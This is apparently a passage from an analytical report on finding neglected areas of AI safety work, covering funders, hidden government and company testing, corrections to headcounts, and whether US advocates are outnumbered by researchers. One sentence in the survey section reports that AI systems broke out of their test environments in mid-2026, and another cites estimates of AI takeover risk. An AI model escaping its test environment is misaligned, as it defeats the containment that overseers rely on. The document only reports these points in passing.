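A missing topic matters more when the funder is large. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, a technical safety group that Coefficient Giving funds, was running on a $36 million grant. The Future of Life Institute's three calls and the Astralis call could together award only about $20.5 million. Organisations tend to plan projects they expect someone to fund, so if the largest funder overlooks a problem, few of them will propose work on it. The lack of proposals can then be mistaken for a lack of good ideas.

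Smaller funders don't always fund problems that the largest one misses. More than 20 other philanthropists had told Coefficient Giving that they wanted to hear about grants it recommended. If its staff miss a problem, those donors may never hear about it either.

Several calls can also have the same funders. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences support both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, and Schmidt Sciences may also pay for some of the Cooperative AI Foundation's projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. When these three programmes all favour technical research, that is weaker evidence that the research is needed than if their funders were unconnected. AI companies also have little reason to pay for advocacy for rules that would restrict them.

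A useful check is to list the original donors behind each call, then ask a funder unconnected to any of them what the other funders are missing.

Dependence on a few donors also makes funding less stable. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two major donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI company valuations could reduce funding for every area at once. Funding could also grow. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of AI safety money depended on AI companies listing on the stock market, and Anthropic has since listed. If Anthropic's employees start giving, an area that lacks only money could be staffed quickly.

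### Checking what happened after the call

A call may lead to less funding than it promised. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting closed in February 2026, and later that month the foundation announced it was winding down its forecasting fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The AI Security Institute said that the Alignment Project would take new applications in summer 2026, but later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The Future of Life Institute isn't taking applications for its fellowships this autumn, including those for doctoral students of US–China AI governance, and hasn't said when they will return.

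More often, a call succeeds and reduces the gap it describes, as a popular list of open problems does. If the Future of Life Institute awarded the full $1.5 million for religious projects, and the 16 winners spent it within a year at $150,000 per FTE, the money would pay for 10 FTEs. If 10 FTEs already worked on religious engagement with AI, the call would double the area's staff and halve the value of adding one more person.

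Before starting work on a topic because of a call, it is worth asking the funder:

1. Whom did you fund, for how long, and how many people will they hire?
2. Did you reject any good proposals for lack of money?
3. What did you hope someone would propose that nobody did?
4. Do you expect to fund this topic again?

The third question is often the most useful because the answer identifies work that had money available but no suitable applicant. The Astralis Foundation is a good funder to ask about middle powers. It expected to make final decisions within eight weeks of each application, so by late December 2026 it should know which parts of its call attracted no applicants it could fund.

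## Allowing for classified, confidential and unpublicised work

All the methods so far depend on what people publish or are willing to tell an outsider. But governments classify some of their work on AI, companies keep some of theirs confidential, and many policy advisers don't publicise what they do. The visible share of an area is the fraction of the work in it that an outsider can find from public sources. If that share is low, an area can look empty even if many people work in it.

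People, topics and results can each be hidden, and each misleads a different method:

| What is hidden | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | An intelligence agency doesn't name its staff | Headcounts are too low |
| Topics | A think tank names its staff but not the subjects of their private memos | Headcounts put people in the wrong areas |
| Results | A government tests an AI system and keeps the findings secret | Paper counts are too low, and open-problem lists include questions that someone has already answered |

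The remedies differ too. Suppose a think tank names all ten of its staff, but three of them spend their time on unpublished memos about AI in nuclear command. Those three are already in the total for the whole field, so adding them would count them twice. They should instead be counted under nuclear command rather than whichever area the think tank's website suggests.

### Government work

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI systems. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The subjects of CAISI's tests are mostly public, but the results often aren't. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often gave CAISI versions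 with fewer safeguards, and its agreements with them allow for testing in classified environments.

In March, NIST (2026) showed slides about this work to an advisory committee. The slides list cyber, chemical and biological capabilities as subjects of CAISI's national security tests. CAISI shares results confidentially with AI companies and passes findings to national security agencies.

The center then became harder to follow. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing what it learned about leading models' capabilities. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release the document or its metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under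 wraps* (Wang, 2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that by November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research.

The center's public reports stopped in 2026, but they would have stopped whether or not the testing continued. Counting them therefore doesn't show whether the testing stopped or how many people still do it.

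Other agencies also contribute people. CAISI leads a taskforce called TRAINS, which coordinates tests of AI for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and other national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members from November 2024, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories joined with it. These laboratories are an obvious place to look for people studying whether AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce.

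The announcement gives no staff numbers, and the possible range is wide. If ten agencies each lent one expert for a day a week, the taskforce would add 2 FTEs. If each lent five experts full time, it would add 50. The taskforce also carries out part of a 2024 national security memorandum on AI. The memorandum has a classified annex, so the public text doesn't include all of its instructions to agencies.

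The Summit respondent who expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism was therefore right that some of them work on related risks. Public documents don't show whether those agencies have enough people for this work.

President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", a White House task force on AI announced in October 2026, is also difficult to assess. Geller noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that it didn't include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Experts thought this could make it harder for the task force to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. That looks like a possible gap, but CISA may be doing relevant work separately. In June, DiMolfetta reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) that, according to unnamed sources, the agency had gained access to an advanced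 Anthropic model. The White House hadn't yet set clear rules for using it, so even with this leak we can infer little about what CISA's staff were doing.

### Confidential work at AI companies

Companies know much more about their own AI systems than outsiders do. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about these systems still rely entirely on tests that the companies run themselves or commission from firms they choose. So many of the people who know whether a particular risk has been studied work for these companies or under contract to them.

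Some contracts let a company redact an outside evaluator's report before publication. A redacted report may still be enough to count people, because a heading such as "tests for biological misuse" shows that somebody ran them even if the findings are blacked out. If a company withholds the whole report, an interviewer can ask the evaluator how many people worked on each subject last year, which many evaluators could answer without revealing anything about a model.

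### Private policy advice

Advisers often have no legal duty of secrecy but keep quiet because officials wouldn't trust them otherwise. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026), who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), estimates that 70% of its work is invisible. This is mostly private memos and letters, each sent to a single policymaker. He guesses that perhaps 90% of the policy work inside government administrations is largely invisible too.

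He gives several examples. A UNESCO working group was drafting a report on "red lines", meaning things that AI systems or their users should never do. The draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems behave, so CeSIA wrote a section on the systems' behaviour, which the group accepted. CeSIA also helped add questions about whistleblower protection to a G7 questionnaire for AI companies. Its staff spent less than a day arranging for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to appear on a popular French YouTube channel, and the interview got over 600,000 views. A search for CeSIA's publications would find none of this work.

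Charbel-Raphael works this way partly because of how France is governed. He thinks two or three people in the executive branch matter more for French AI policy than the whole parliament, and an adviser who embarrasses one of them in public may lose access to all of them. In countries where legislatures have more influence over AI, more of the work may be visible.

The percentages are rough. Charbel-Raphael doesn't explain how he calculated the 70%, and the 90% is a guess about organisations he mostly sees from outside. He also has an interest in persuading people that invisible work matters. A commenter who works closely with French AI safety groups doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the successes Charbel-Raphael partly credited to it. He replied that he had meant to show that invisible work exists, and he edited the post to clarify that CeSIA wasn't involved in most of his examples.

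Dividing CeSIA's headcount by 0.3 would also be a mistake, because the 70% describes its work and an outsider can easily find the organisation. The figure is more useful for correcting a count of its publications, or as a warning that its website is a poor guide to how its staff divide their time.

### A disagreement about missing publications

Unpublished research can mislead people in the same way. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy argued that the field didn't know which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, and warned that several people, including him, had spent years trying to find out without much success.

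This surprised one reader, who thought almost nobody had tried. The reader had seen hardly any publications that listed plausible goals or worked through possible futures. They had also asked people at several leading institutes, who repeatedly said this kind of policy research wasn't happening. Yet they had found it fairly easy to come up with useful goals, such as making sure the people in charge are well prepared to make decisions in a crisis.

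Muehlhauser replied that few people were doing such work at any given time, but people had done a fair amount of non-public work over the years. It had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. People disputed even the reader's own suggestions, in some cases because they doubted the suggestions would matter much.

The reader was therefore roughly right about how few people were working on the problem in 2021. The hidden attempts matter more for tractability, because if several capable people have tried and failed, the next person will probably achieve less than a newcomer would expect from the empty literature. The reader also suspected that the two of them meant different things by "setting intermediate goals", in which case some of their disagreement was about what the area includes.

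Asking around didn't prevent the mistake, because the people at those institutes either didn't know about the private work or didn't think it counted. It would have been better to ask someone who had been in the field longer, and to use the interview protocol's question about who had tried before and why they stopped.

Unpublished work isn't always secret, either. Rethink Priorities ran its 2022 survey on intermediate goals partly in response to Muehlhauser's complaint. The results were at first available only on request, but Rethink Priorities approved every request, usually within a day, and so many people asked that the folder reached its sharing limit.

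### Correcting a headcount

If someone can estimate the visible share, correcting the headcount is simple:

true N = visible N ÷ visible share.

Suppose a search finds six people advising ministers on AI, and the visible share is 30%. The true number is then 6 / 0.3 = 20. Under the 1/N rule, the estimated value of one more person is proportional to 1/20 instead of 1/6, a 70% reduction. In general, the correction multiplies the estimated value of one more person by the visible share.

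If every area had the same visible share, the correction would therefore leave their ranking unchanged. It matters when some areas are more hidden than others. In this invented example, it reverses the order:

| Area | Visible people | Visible share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising ministers | 6 | 30% | 20 |
| Public campaigning | 12 | 80% | 15 |

Before the correction, advising ministers looks half as well staffed as campaigning. Afterwards, it looks better staffed.

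The visible share is hard to estimate, but one approach is to use a similar past project whose membership is no longer secret. If a former official can name the 20 people who worked on it, and public sources from the time mention only six of them, the visible share was 30%. With only 20 names, though, the underlying share could easily be between 15% and 50%, so six visible advisers on the current project could mean a total of 12 to 40.

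The estimate will also be too high if the most secret projects never become public, since they can't be included in the comparison.

The formula fails when a search finds nobody, because zero divided by any share is still zero. If each person has a 30% chance of being visible, the chance of missing all eight people on a team is 0.7 to the power of 8, or about 6%, so a search that finds nobody can't rule out a team of seven or eight. This calculation also assumes that each person's visibility is independent of the others'. If all eight work in the same classified office, a search may well miss the whole team.

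### Why the corrected number can mislead

People working in secret may be working on a different problem from the one being assessed. CAISI's NIST slides list five areas of focus, including helping the US economy adopt AI, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. Somebody who tests whether a Chinese model is easy to hijack is doing national security work on AI, but should count towards the number working on loss of control only if the tests are relevant to it.

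The same problem arises with ordinary civil servants. In an online careers discussion, one person argued that AI policy was less neglected than people thought, because the UK government had more than 50 AI policy jobs and each advert attracted 50–100 applicants. Someone else replied that most of those applicants weren't interested in reducing existential risk. Both could be right, since the second person was counting people in only a small part of AI policy.

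Hidden results are also less useful to everyone else. The 1/N rule assumes that earlier workers have already solved the easier problems. But if a classified team has designed a good test for biological misuse, a company or a foreign government without access to it still needs one. An outsider who designs a public version would repeat the team's work, but the public version could still be very valuable.

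One way to allow for this is to count each hidden person as a fraction of a visible one:

effective N = visible N + w × hidden N,

where w is the share of the hidden work that makes a newcomer's work unnecessary. In the example with six visible and 14 hidden people, a w of 1 gives 20, as before. If w is 0.5, the effective number is 13, and the value of one more person falls by 54% instead of 70%. If the hidden team's work is irrelevant to the newcomer's, w is 0 and no correction is needed.

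The quality of hidden work is another reason to give it less weight. A commenter on Charbel-Raphael's post pointed out that invisible work gets no public criticism and that nobody sees it fail. If only a few officials matter, bad advice from one organisation may also make them less willing to listen to anyone else. An area with plenty of advisers could then still need a good one.

Finally, assuming that outsiders see a small enough share of the work can explain away any gap. Someone who counts six people advising ministers and assumes they are only 1% of the total would estimate 600, more than McAleese's estimate for the whole non-technical field. An assumption like that needs evidence, some of which is available without anyone revealing a secret.

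### Checking without learning secrets

An agency's budget limits how many people it can employ. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. That would pay for 67 people at $150,000 per FTE, or 33 at $300,000. The second estimate may be closer to the truth because testing AI also requires computing power. Either way, the center can't have hundreds of undisclosed staff. The limit doesn't apply to TRAINS as a whole, since other agencies pay the experts they lend to it.

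Job adverts show which skills a secretive employer wants. According to its recruitment page on the NIST website, CAISI received 17 tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, including national security evaluations and research on AI security. CAISI also invites guest researchers and nonprofits to collaborate. Those partners may be able to describe their part of the work. The slides for the advisory committee list several of them, including METR, RAND and SecureBio.

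Military procurement records are sometimes public. A CSET review of Chinese military procurement documents, cited by the Institute for Security and Technology, found sustained interest in using AI to detect American naval and space assets. These records can show that a government is paying for work on a subject, though a tender may not lead to a contract, and a contract may not include the number of people employed.

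Oversight bodies can get information that the public can't. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, and any answers they publish will be worth reading. Draft laws can also show that someone is working on a problem. In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. At least a few congressional staff must therefore have worked on keeping AI out of nuclear command, though no philanthropic call named that topic.

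Freedom-of-information requests are slower and less reliable. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the White House's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

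Records of meetings can show who advises officials in private, even when they don't reveal what was said. Charbel-Raphael's follow-up post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The 13 meetings outside industry are a better starting point for estimating how many people advise the Commission on catastrophic risks, since most of the company lobbyists were probably working on something else.

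Former officials can often describe how an office is organised even when they can't discuss its findings. Two of them told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and an interviewer should offer anonymity too. It also helps to ask a question they can answer without revealing secrets, such as "If I paid someone outside government to work on this for two years, would they be wasting their time?"

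### Surveying people who have seen the secret work

Researchers can use a survey to put such questions to many insiders at once. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' experience. They came from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence community, Congress and elsewhere. The institute kept individual responses confidential and published only combined figures and unattributed quotations.

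National security practitioners and policymakers rarely answer surveys. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the study, said her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach in the past.

The respondents agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. 59% chose speed of response as a shortfall in defending against AI threats, 48% chose laws and regulations, and 38% chose coordination between government and companies. The institute reports that respondents saw no official mechanism for acting on a warning sign that humans were losing control of an AI system.

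The people reporting these gaps include current and former officials with experience in intelligence and defence, so it is much less plausible that the government is dealing with the gaps in secret than it would be if only outsiders had reported them. CAISI's 40 evaluations are consistent with their reports, because an office with $10 million a year can run tests and still be far too small.

The survey may still miss secret projects, because governments divide secret work into compartments and an official in one agency may know nothing about a project in another. The published figures don't separate current officials from people who left years ago, whose knowledge may be out of date. The survey also closed before several incidents in July and August in which AI systems broke out of their test environments, and governments may have assigned more people to loss of control since then.

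A follow-up survey could include more direct questions about hidden work. For each area, respondents could estimate what percentage of the people working on it an outsider could find, and say whether a newcomer without a security clearance would mostly repeat what others have done. Their answers would provide estimates of the visible share and of w without requiring them to describe any project.

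### When "covered" means one talk

People can also make the opposite mistake of thinking someone is working on a problem when nobody is. Charbel-Raphael writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that senior people have often told him an institution was "already covered". When he looked into it, this sometimes meant that one person had given one talk there in 2023. As far as he knows, CeSIA was the first organisation to give private presentations on loss of control at three major international institutions.

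Charbel-Raphael acknowledges that he runs a think tank that does this kind of work, which is a reason to discount his argument somewhat. His two posts are also in some tension. If most policy advice is invisible, other people could have given private presentations at those three institutions without his knowing. But the claim that there was a single talk three years ago is specific enough to check, and such a talk could plausibly lead to a rumour that an institution is covered.

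A funder who believes the rumour may reject a proposal as duplication, and nobody will then work on the area because everyone thinks others already do. Charbel-Raphael adds that even actual duplication can be useful in advocacy, since officials rarely change their minds after one conversation and take an idea more seriously when they hear it from several independent people. By that reasoning, a second adviser might add nearly as much as the first, or more.

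The remedy is to convert each claim of coverage into FTEs. Anyone who says an institution is covered should be able to name who works with it, on which subject, for how many days a year and when they last did it. A talk that took two days to prepare and deliver in 2023 counts as about 0.01 FTE for that year and nothing for 2026. If five organisations each send someone to work with the institution for two weeks a year, the total is only about 0.2 FTE.

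It also helps to ask the institution's own officials who has briefed them on the subject in the past year. They know about private briefings that other advocates haven't heard of, and can say whether the person who gave the talk in 2023 came back.

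## Combining the evidence in one case, US policy advocacy

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had three to four researchers for every advocate, and argued that many researchers should switch to advocacy. An advocate is someone whose job is to persuade legislators, officials or the public to adopt a policy. Other writers have repeated the ratio when arguing for more advocacy, so this possible shortage of advocates is worth testing with all the methods together.

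### Where the ratio comes from

Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for laws against catastrophic risks from AI. He had spent three years in the field and expected his list of organisations to be reasonably complete. He spent a few hours classifying their staff by job title, using their public websites and some help from LinkedIn. A "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He counted 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, or about 3.6 to 1.

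Other reasonable decisions would have given different ratios:

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's original | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding the ten people at CAIP as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Allowing for researchers' part-time advocacy | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |
| Both of these changes | 180 | 75 | 2.4 |
| Adding Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
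| Adding 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

Green-Lowe left out CAIP's staff because he thought they would very likely all have to find jobs in other fields soon. He also made the allowance for part-time advocacy, which assumes that researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as full-time advocates. He excluded Epoch AI because it mostly forecasts trends in AI. He excluded the British groups because he was counting people who work on US policy, though he thought much of the groups' research was relevant to US policy.

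Job titles are a rough way to tell researchers from advocates. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes its team as dedicated to policy advocacy, but Green-Lowe's rule would count a senior policy analyst there as a researcher. Still, about 73 of the 202.5 people counted as researchers, more than a third, would have to actually be advocates for the two groups to be equal. Researchers therefore probably outnumbered advocates in 2025.

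Leaving out government employees is harder to defend. Green-Lowe excluded them because they aren't supposed to promote particular policies, but a congressional aide who persuades a senator to sponsor a bill is doing much the same work as an advocate.

He also had an interest in the result, since he led an advocacy group that was running out of money. He didn't publish his list, partly because some groups prefer to keep a low profile, but he offered to share it privately with people with a good reason to see it. Anyone planning to spend much money because of the ratio should ask for the list, or have two people rebuild it separately and compare their classifications.

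### Three sources and one count

Dickens's 2025 review and Charbel-Raphael's 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, both rely on Green-Lowe for the ratio of researchers to advocates, so neither independently confirms it. Dickens covered 34 areas and 77 organisations and recommended more advocacy, but made no serious count of researchers and advocates himself. The essay reports about 3.6 researchers per advocate and cites Dickens as further support.

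The essay also says that only about a fifth of the roughly 500 non-technical people in AI safety are "knocking on doors". This seems to restate the earlier ratio rather than add a separate finding, because one advocate for every 3.6 researchers makes advocates 22% of the total. If so, the figure comes from applying an American ratio to McAleese's worldwide headcount. In McAleese's table, only 16% of FTEs are in advocacy.

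A former CAIP employee went further and suggested that five to one was more realistic, without giving a new count.

The remedy is to trace each figure to whoever collected the data, and count each collection once. Suppose someone thinks a shortage has a 50% chance of being real, and that a count like Green-Lowe's is three times as likely to appear if it is real as if it isn't. One such count raises the probability of a shortage to 75%, no matter how many people report it. Three independent counts would raise it to 96%, because the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1.

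Most pairs of sources are only partly independent. A useful test is to ask whether a mistake in the first source would also appear in the second.

### Evidence from elsewhere

McAleese's headcount passes much of that test. He compiled his own list and classified whole organisations instead of individuals. In his original table, researchers outnumber advocates by two to one if we ignore the governance category, and by nearly five to one if we count everyone in it as a researcher. But both men relied heavily on websites, so both would miss an advocate whose employer doesn't list staff. McAleese also counted people worldwide, not just in the US.

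Lobbying records are more independent because they come from legal filings. For *Generative Influence*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched US disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, had lobbied on these subjects in 2025. One lobbyist can have several clients, so they also counted lobbyist-client pairs. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairs, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients for the remaining 1,094.

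Those 1,094 pairings can't confirm Green-Lowe's total, because the lobbyists also work on other issues. Many of them work on matters unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as university research budgets. If each pairing took 5% of a lobbyist's year, the pairings would add up to 55 FTEs, almost exactly his figure for advocates. At 1% the total would be 11, and at 20% it would be 219.

The filings are good evidence that companies' lobbyists greatly outnumber everyone else's. That might be a reason to want more advocates, but it doesn't show that advocates are scarce compared with researchers.

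Grant records provide another rough check. The former CAIP employee looked through funders' public lists and found that less than 2% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy. After allowing for unreported grants, the employee's best guess was 2.5% of about $800 million a year, or $20 million. At $300,000 per FTE, that would pay for 67 people, which is close to Green-Lowe's 55.75 plus the ten at CAIP. But the employee's range of 1–15% would pay for 27 to 400 people, so the match is partly luck. The employee had also worked for Green-Lowe and shared his view that advocacy needed more money.

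To see what advocates ask for, Charbel-Raphael and his colleagues searched 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. They found "superintelligence" in 15 of them and "takeover" in one. A commenter objected that people can describe these risks in other words, checked every submission with a language model, and counted 108 (7%) that raised loss of control or something similar. Charbel-Raphael replied that only about nine (0.6%) described a threat to humanity's existence or control over its future. By either count, few of the groups that took part raised the subject. But the consultation was international, so it is weak evidence about US advocacy.

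The essay also cites a tracker of members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. The tracker listed about 40 by mid-2026, or 7% of Congress, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay gives a doubling time of 5.5 months, but growth from a handful to 40 in over three years is closer to doubling once a year. A low number could mean there are too few advocates, or that legislators have heard the arguments and aren't interested.

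Two findings from earlier sections also support the claim. Attendees at the February 2026 Summit most often chose advocacy as a sub-field needing more resources, though some may have read Green-Lowe's posts first. Employers told MATS Research that candidates lacked government experience. This is better evidence because it concerns actual hiring.

### Does the ratio show a shortage?

More researchers than advocates could be the right balance. The 1/N rule shows what else we need to know:

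value of one more advocate ÷ value of one more researcher = (value of advocacy ÷ value of research) × (researchers ÷ advocates).

Here, the value of advocacy or research means its importance times its tractability. One more advocate adds 3.6 times as much as one more researcher if advocacy and research are equally valuable, and the same amount if research is 3.6 times as valuable.

Green-Lowe argues that research is worth less when there are few advocates, because it helps only through the people who use it. He compares this to a building site. With 1,000 workers, it makes sense for one to be a full-time surveyor, since a better layout helps everyone else build faster, but with two workers, a full-time surveyor leaves only one person to build. A paper that makes every advocate 1% more effective is worth about half an advocate if there are 56, and more than five if there are 560.

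Green-Lowe extended this to a scale of how far each kind of work is from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing and enforcing laws is level 0, advocacy is level 1, drafting specific policies is level 2, commenting on proposals is level 3, and general theory is level 4. Work at level 4 helps only if people at every level below it do their work too. He thought that most AI governance research was at the upper levels, and that perhaps 10–20% of the field should be drafting policies.

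The analogy has two weaknesses. First, a surveyor's work helps one site, but anyone can use a published paper, including civil servants, advocates in other countries and people who join the field years later. The number of American advocates therefore understates how many people a researcher can help. Second, the scale puts government at the centre, so by the same reasoning officials should outnumber advocates. Some researchers might therefore do more good by taking government jobs, an option the ratio leaves out.

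Charbel-Raphael argues that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt safety measures they already know about. The nonprofit SaferAI gives Anthropic the highest score of any company for managing risks, at 35%, but a company that combined the best practices of all the rated companies would score 59%. He concludes that getting companies to adopt these measures takes laws, and that passing those laws takes politicians who understand the problem. To show how much could be at stake, he cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world makes roughly today's level of effort, and at 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt later raised the second estimate to about 19%.

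These numbers are a reason to do research as well as advocacy. Even a company that copied all the best practices would fall 41 percentage points short of a perfect score, and someone has to work out how to close that gap. Greenblatt's estimates, if they are right, show that an international agreement would be extremely valuable, but not how much one more advocate would improve the chances of getting one.

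**A commenter on the essay gave another reason research may still be needed.** If future AI systems keep learning after release, tests designed for today's systems may stop working, and a law that requires those tests would protect people less than its supporters expect. Charbel-Raphael agrees that current methods may fail on more advanced systems, but he thinks governments should require companies to test systems and report incidents anyway, partly because that would reveal when the methods stop working.

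How easily advocates can persuade people also matters. Charbel-Raphael supports his case for repeating the same message by citing a study of doorstep canvassing, in which ten-minute conversations changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Such small effects are a reason to hire more advocates, but they also mean each advocate achieves less.

Progress is possible, though. Dickens points out that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, passed the state legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it.

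**Advocacy can also backfire.** One commenter on Green-Lowe's posts argued that advocates had worked mainly with the Biden administration, and that its adoption of their ideas turned Republicans against them. Green-Lowe thought this opposition was weak enough to overcome, and advised advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. Dickens found in earlier research that peaceful protests tend to increase public support. He infers that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to backfire, but acknowledges having no direct evidence for this.

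Advocacy could also backfire by producing a badly designed law. Dickens isn't very worried about this, because legislators can pass a better law later. But Congress has historically repealed fewer than one federal law in full per two-year term, on average, so it may be safer to propose laws that expire unless Congress renews them.

Finally, much persuasion happens in private. If outsiders could find 90% of the researchers but only half of the advocates, the true ratio of researchers to advocates would be about 2 to 1.

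### What has changed since the count

CAIP closed later in 2025 for lack of money. In two years, its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills. Green-Lowe was right to leave CAIP's ten people out of the ratio if none of them found another advocacy job. If all ten did, the ratio should be 3.1.

CAIP closed for several reasons, so its closure is not clear evidence that advocacy is short of money. The former employee first assumed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after speaking to people who knew the funders. CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable roles and lost two founding members early. Funders also set a high bar for advocacy groups because they feared that a clumsy one could do harm.

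US tax law is another obstacle, because donations to groups that mainly lobby aren't tax-deductible. This obstacle has little to do with the value of the work, so the low headcount is better evidence of a real gap.

Meanwhile, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has grown quickly. Its 2024 job advert, *Chief of Staff*, gave an expected size of 8–10 staff by the end of that year. By spring 2026 it had 34 employees, according to the notes of the contractor who mapped the field for MATS. Legis1, a political data service, reports that ARI had spent $2.81 million on lobbying since April 2024 and hired a fourth outside firm in January 2026. That firm brought in two first-time federal lobbyists. ARI's political action committee was filing election reports by June (ARI PAC, 2026).

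If ARI has added 20 people since Green-Lowe's count, half of them advocates, that alone would lower the ratio from 3.6 to about 3.2. ARI's lobbying budget is still small compared with a large company's. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That is about twice what ARI had spent in roughly its first two years of lobbying.

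Election spending has changed far more. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that political action committees (PACs) focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the November 2026 midterms. Of this, $44.4 million came from groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million from groups close to the technology industry. An October article, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count much of the money twice.

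Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure for the industry, over $180 million. That figure covers what AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups, not what the groups spent. It also counts Anthropic as part of the industry, whereas Gage puts the groups Anthropic funds on the safety side. A funder who compared $180 million with $44.4 million could therefore count some of the same money on both sides.

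The industry's lead has also shrunk. Its largest PAC, Leading the Future, reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

This money probably pays for few advocates, because election groups spend heavily on advertising. If a tenth of the $44.4 million went to staff at $300,000 per FTE, it would support about 15 people for a year. Charbel-Raphael also argues that these groups try to influence voters and rarely reach the officials and advisers who write and enforce rules.

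Some of the new money does go to persuading politicians' supporters between elections. In July, Public First Action, which Anthropic funds, started a $15 million project to win over Republicans and other conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. Brad Carson, who speaks for Public First, is also ARI's president, so a headcount or a set of interviews should include him only once.

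Candidates who favour regulation did well in November, but it is hard to tell how much the spending helped. Gage notes that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and that most of the candidates pro-regulation groups campaigned against were Republicans. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes AI's effect on the congressional results as unclear.

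The party split matters more for finding gaps. The Democrats that Public First's network supported won, but most of the Republicans it supported lost. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, another advocate who works only with Democrats could add little or even do harm. An advocate whom Republicans trust could be much more useful, but a count of all advocates wouldn't show the difference.

### Scoring the case

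The scores below range from 0 (no support) to 3 (evidence strong enough to act on by itself). They are judgements, and someone else could reasonably differ by a point on any of them.

| Method | Evidence that advocates are understaffed | Independent of Green-Lowe? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people | More researchers than advocates in his count and probably in McAleese's | Partly | 2 |
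| Counting documents | Few UN submissions mention catastrophic risks | Yes | 1 |
| Reading research agendas | Almost none, because the lists mostly contain research questions | Yes | 0 |
| Surveying experts | Summit attendees most often chose advocacy | Partly | 1 |
| Interviewing employers | Candidates lack government experience | Yes | 2 |
| Reading calls and grants | Little money for direct advocacy in 2025, but far more for elections in 2026 | Partly | 1 |
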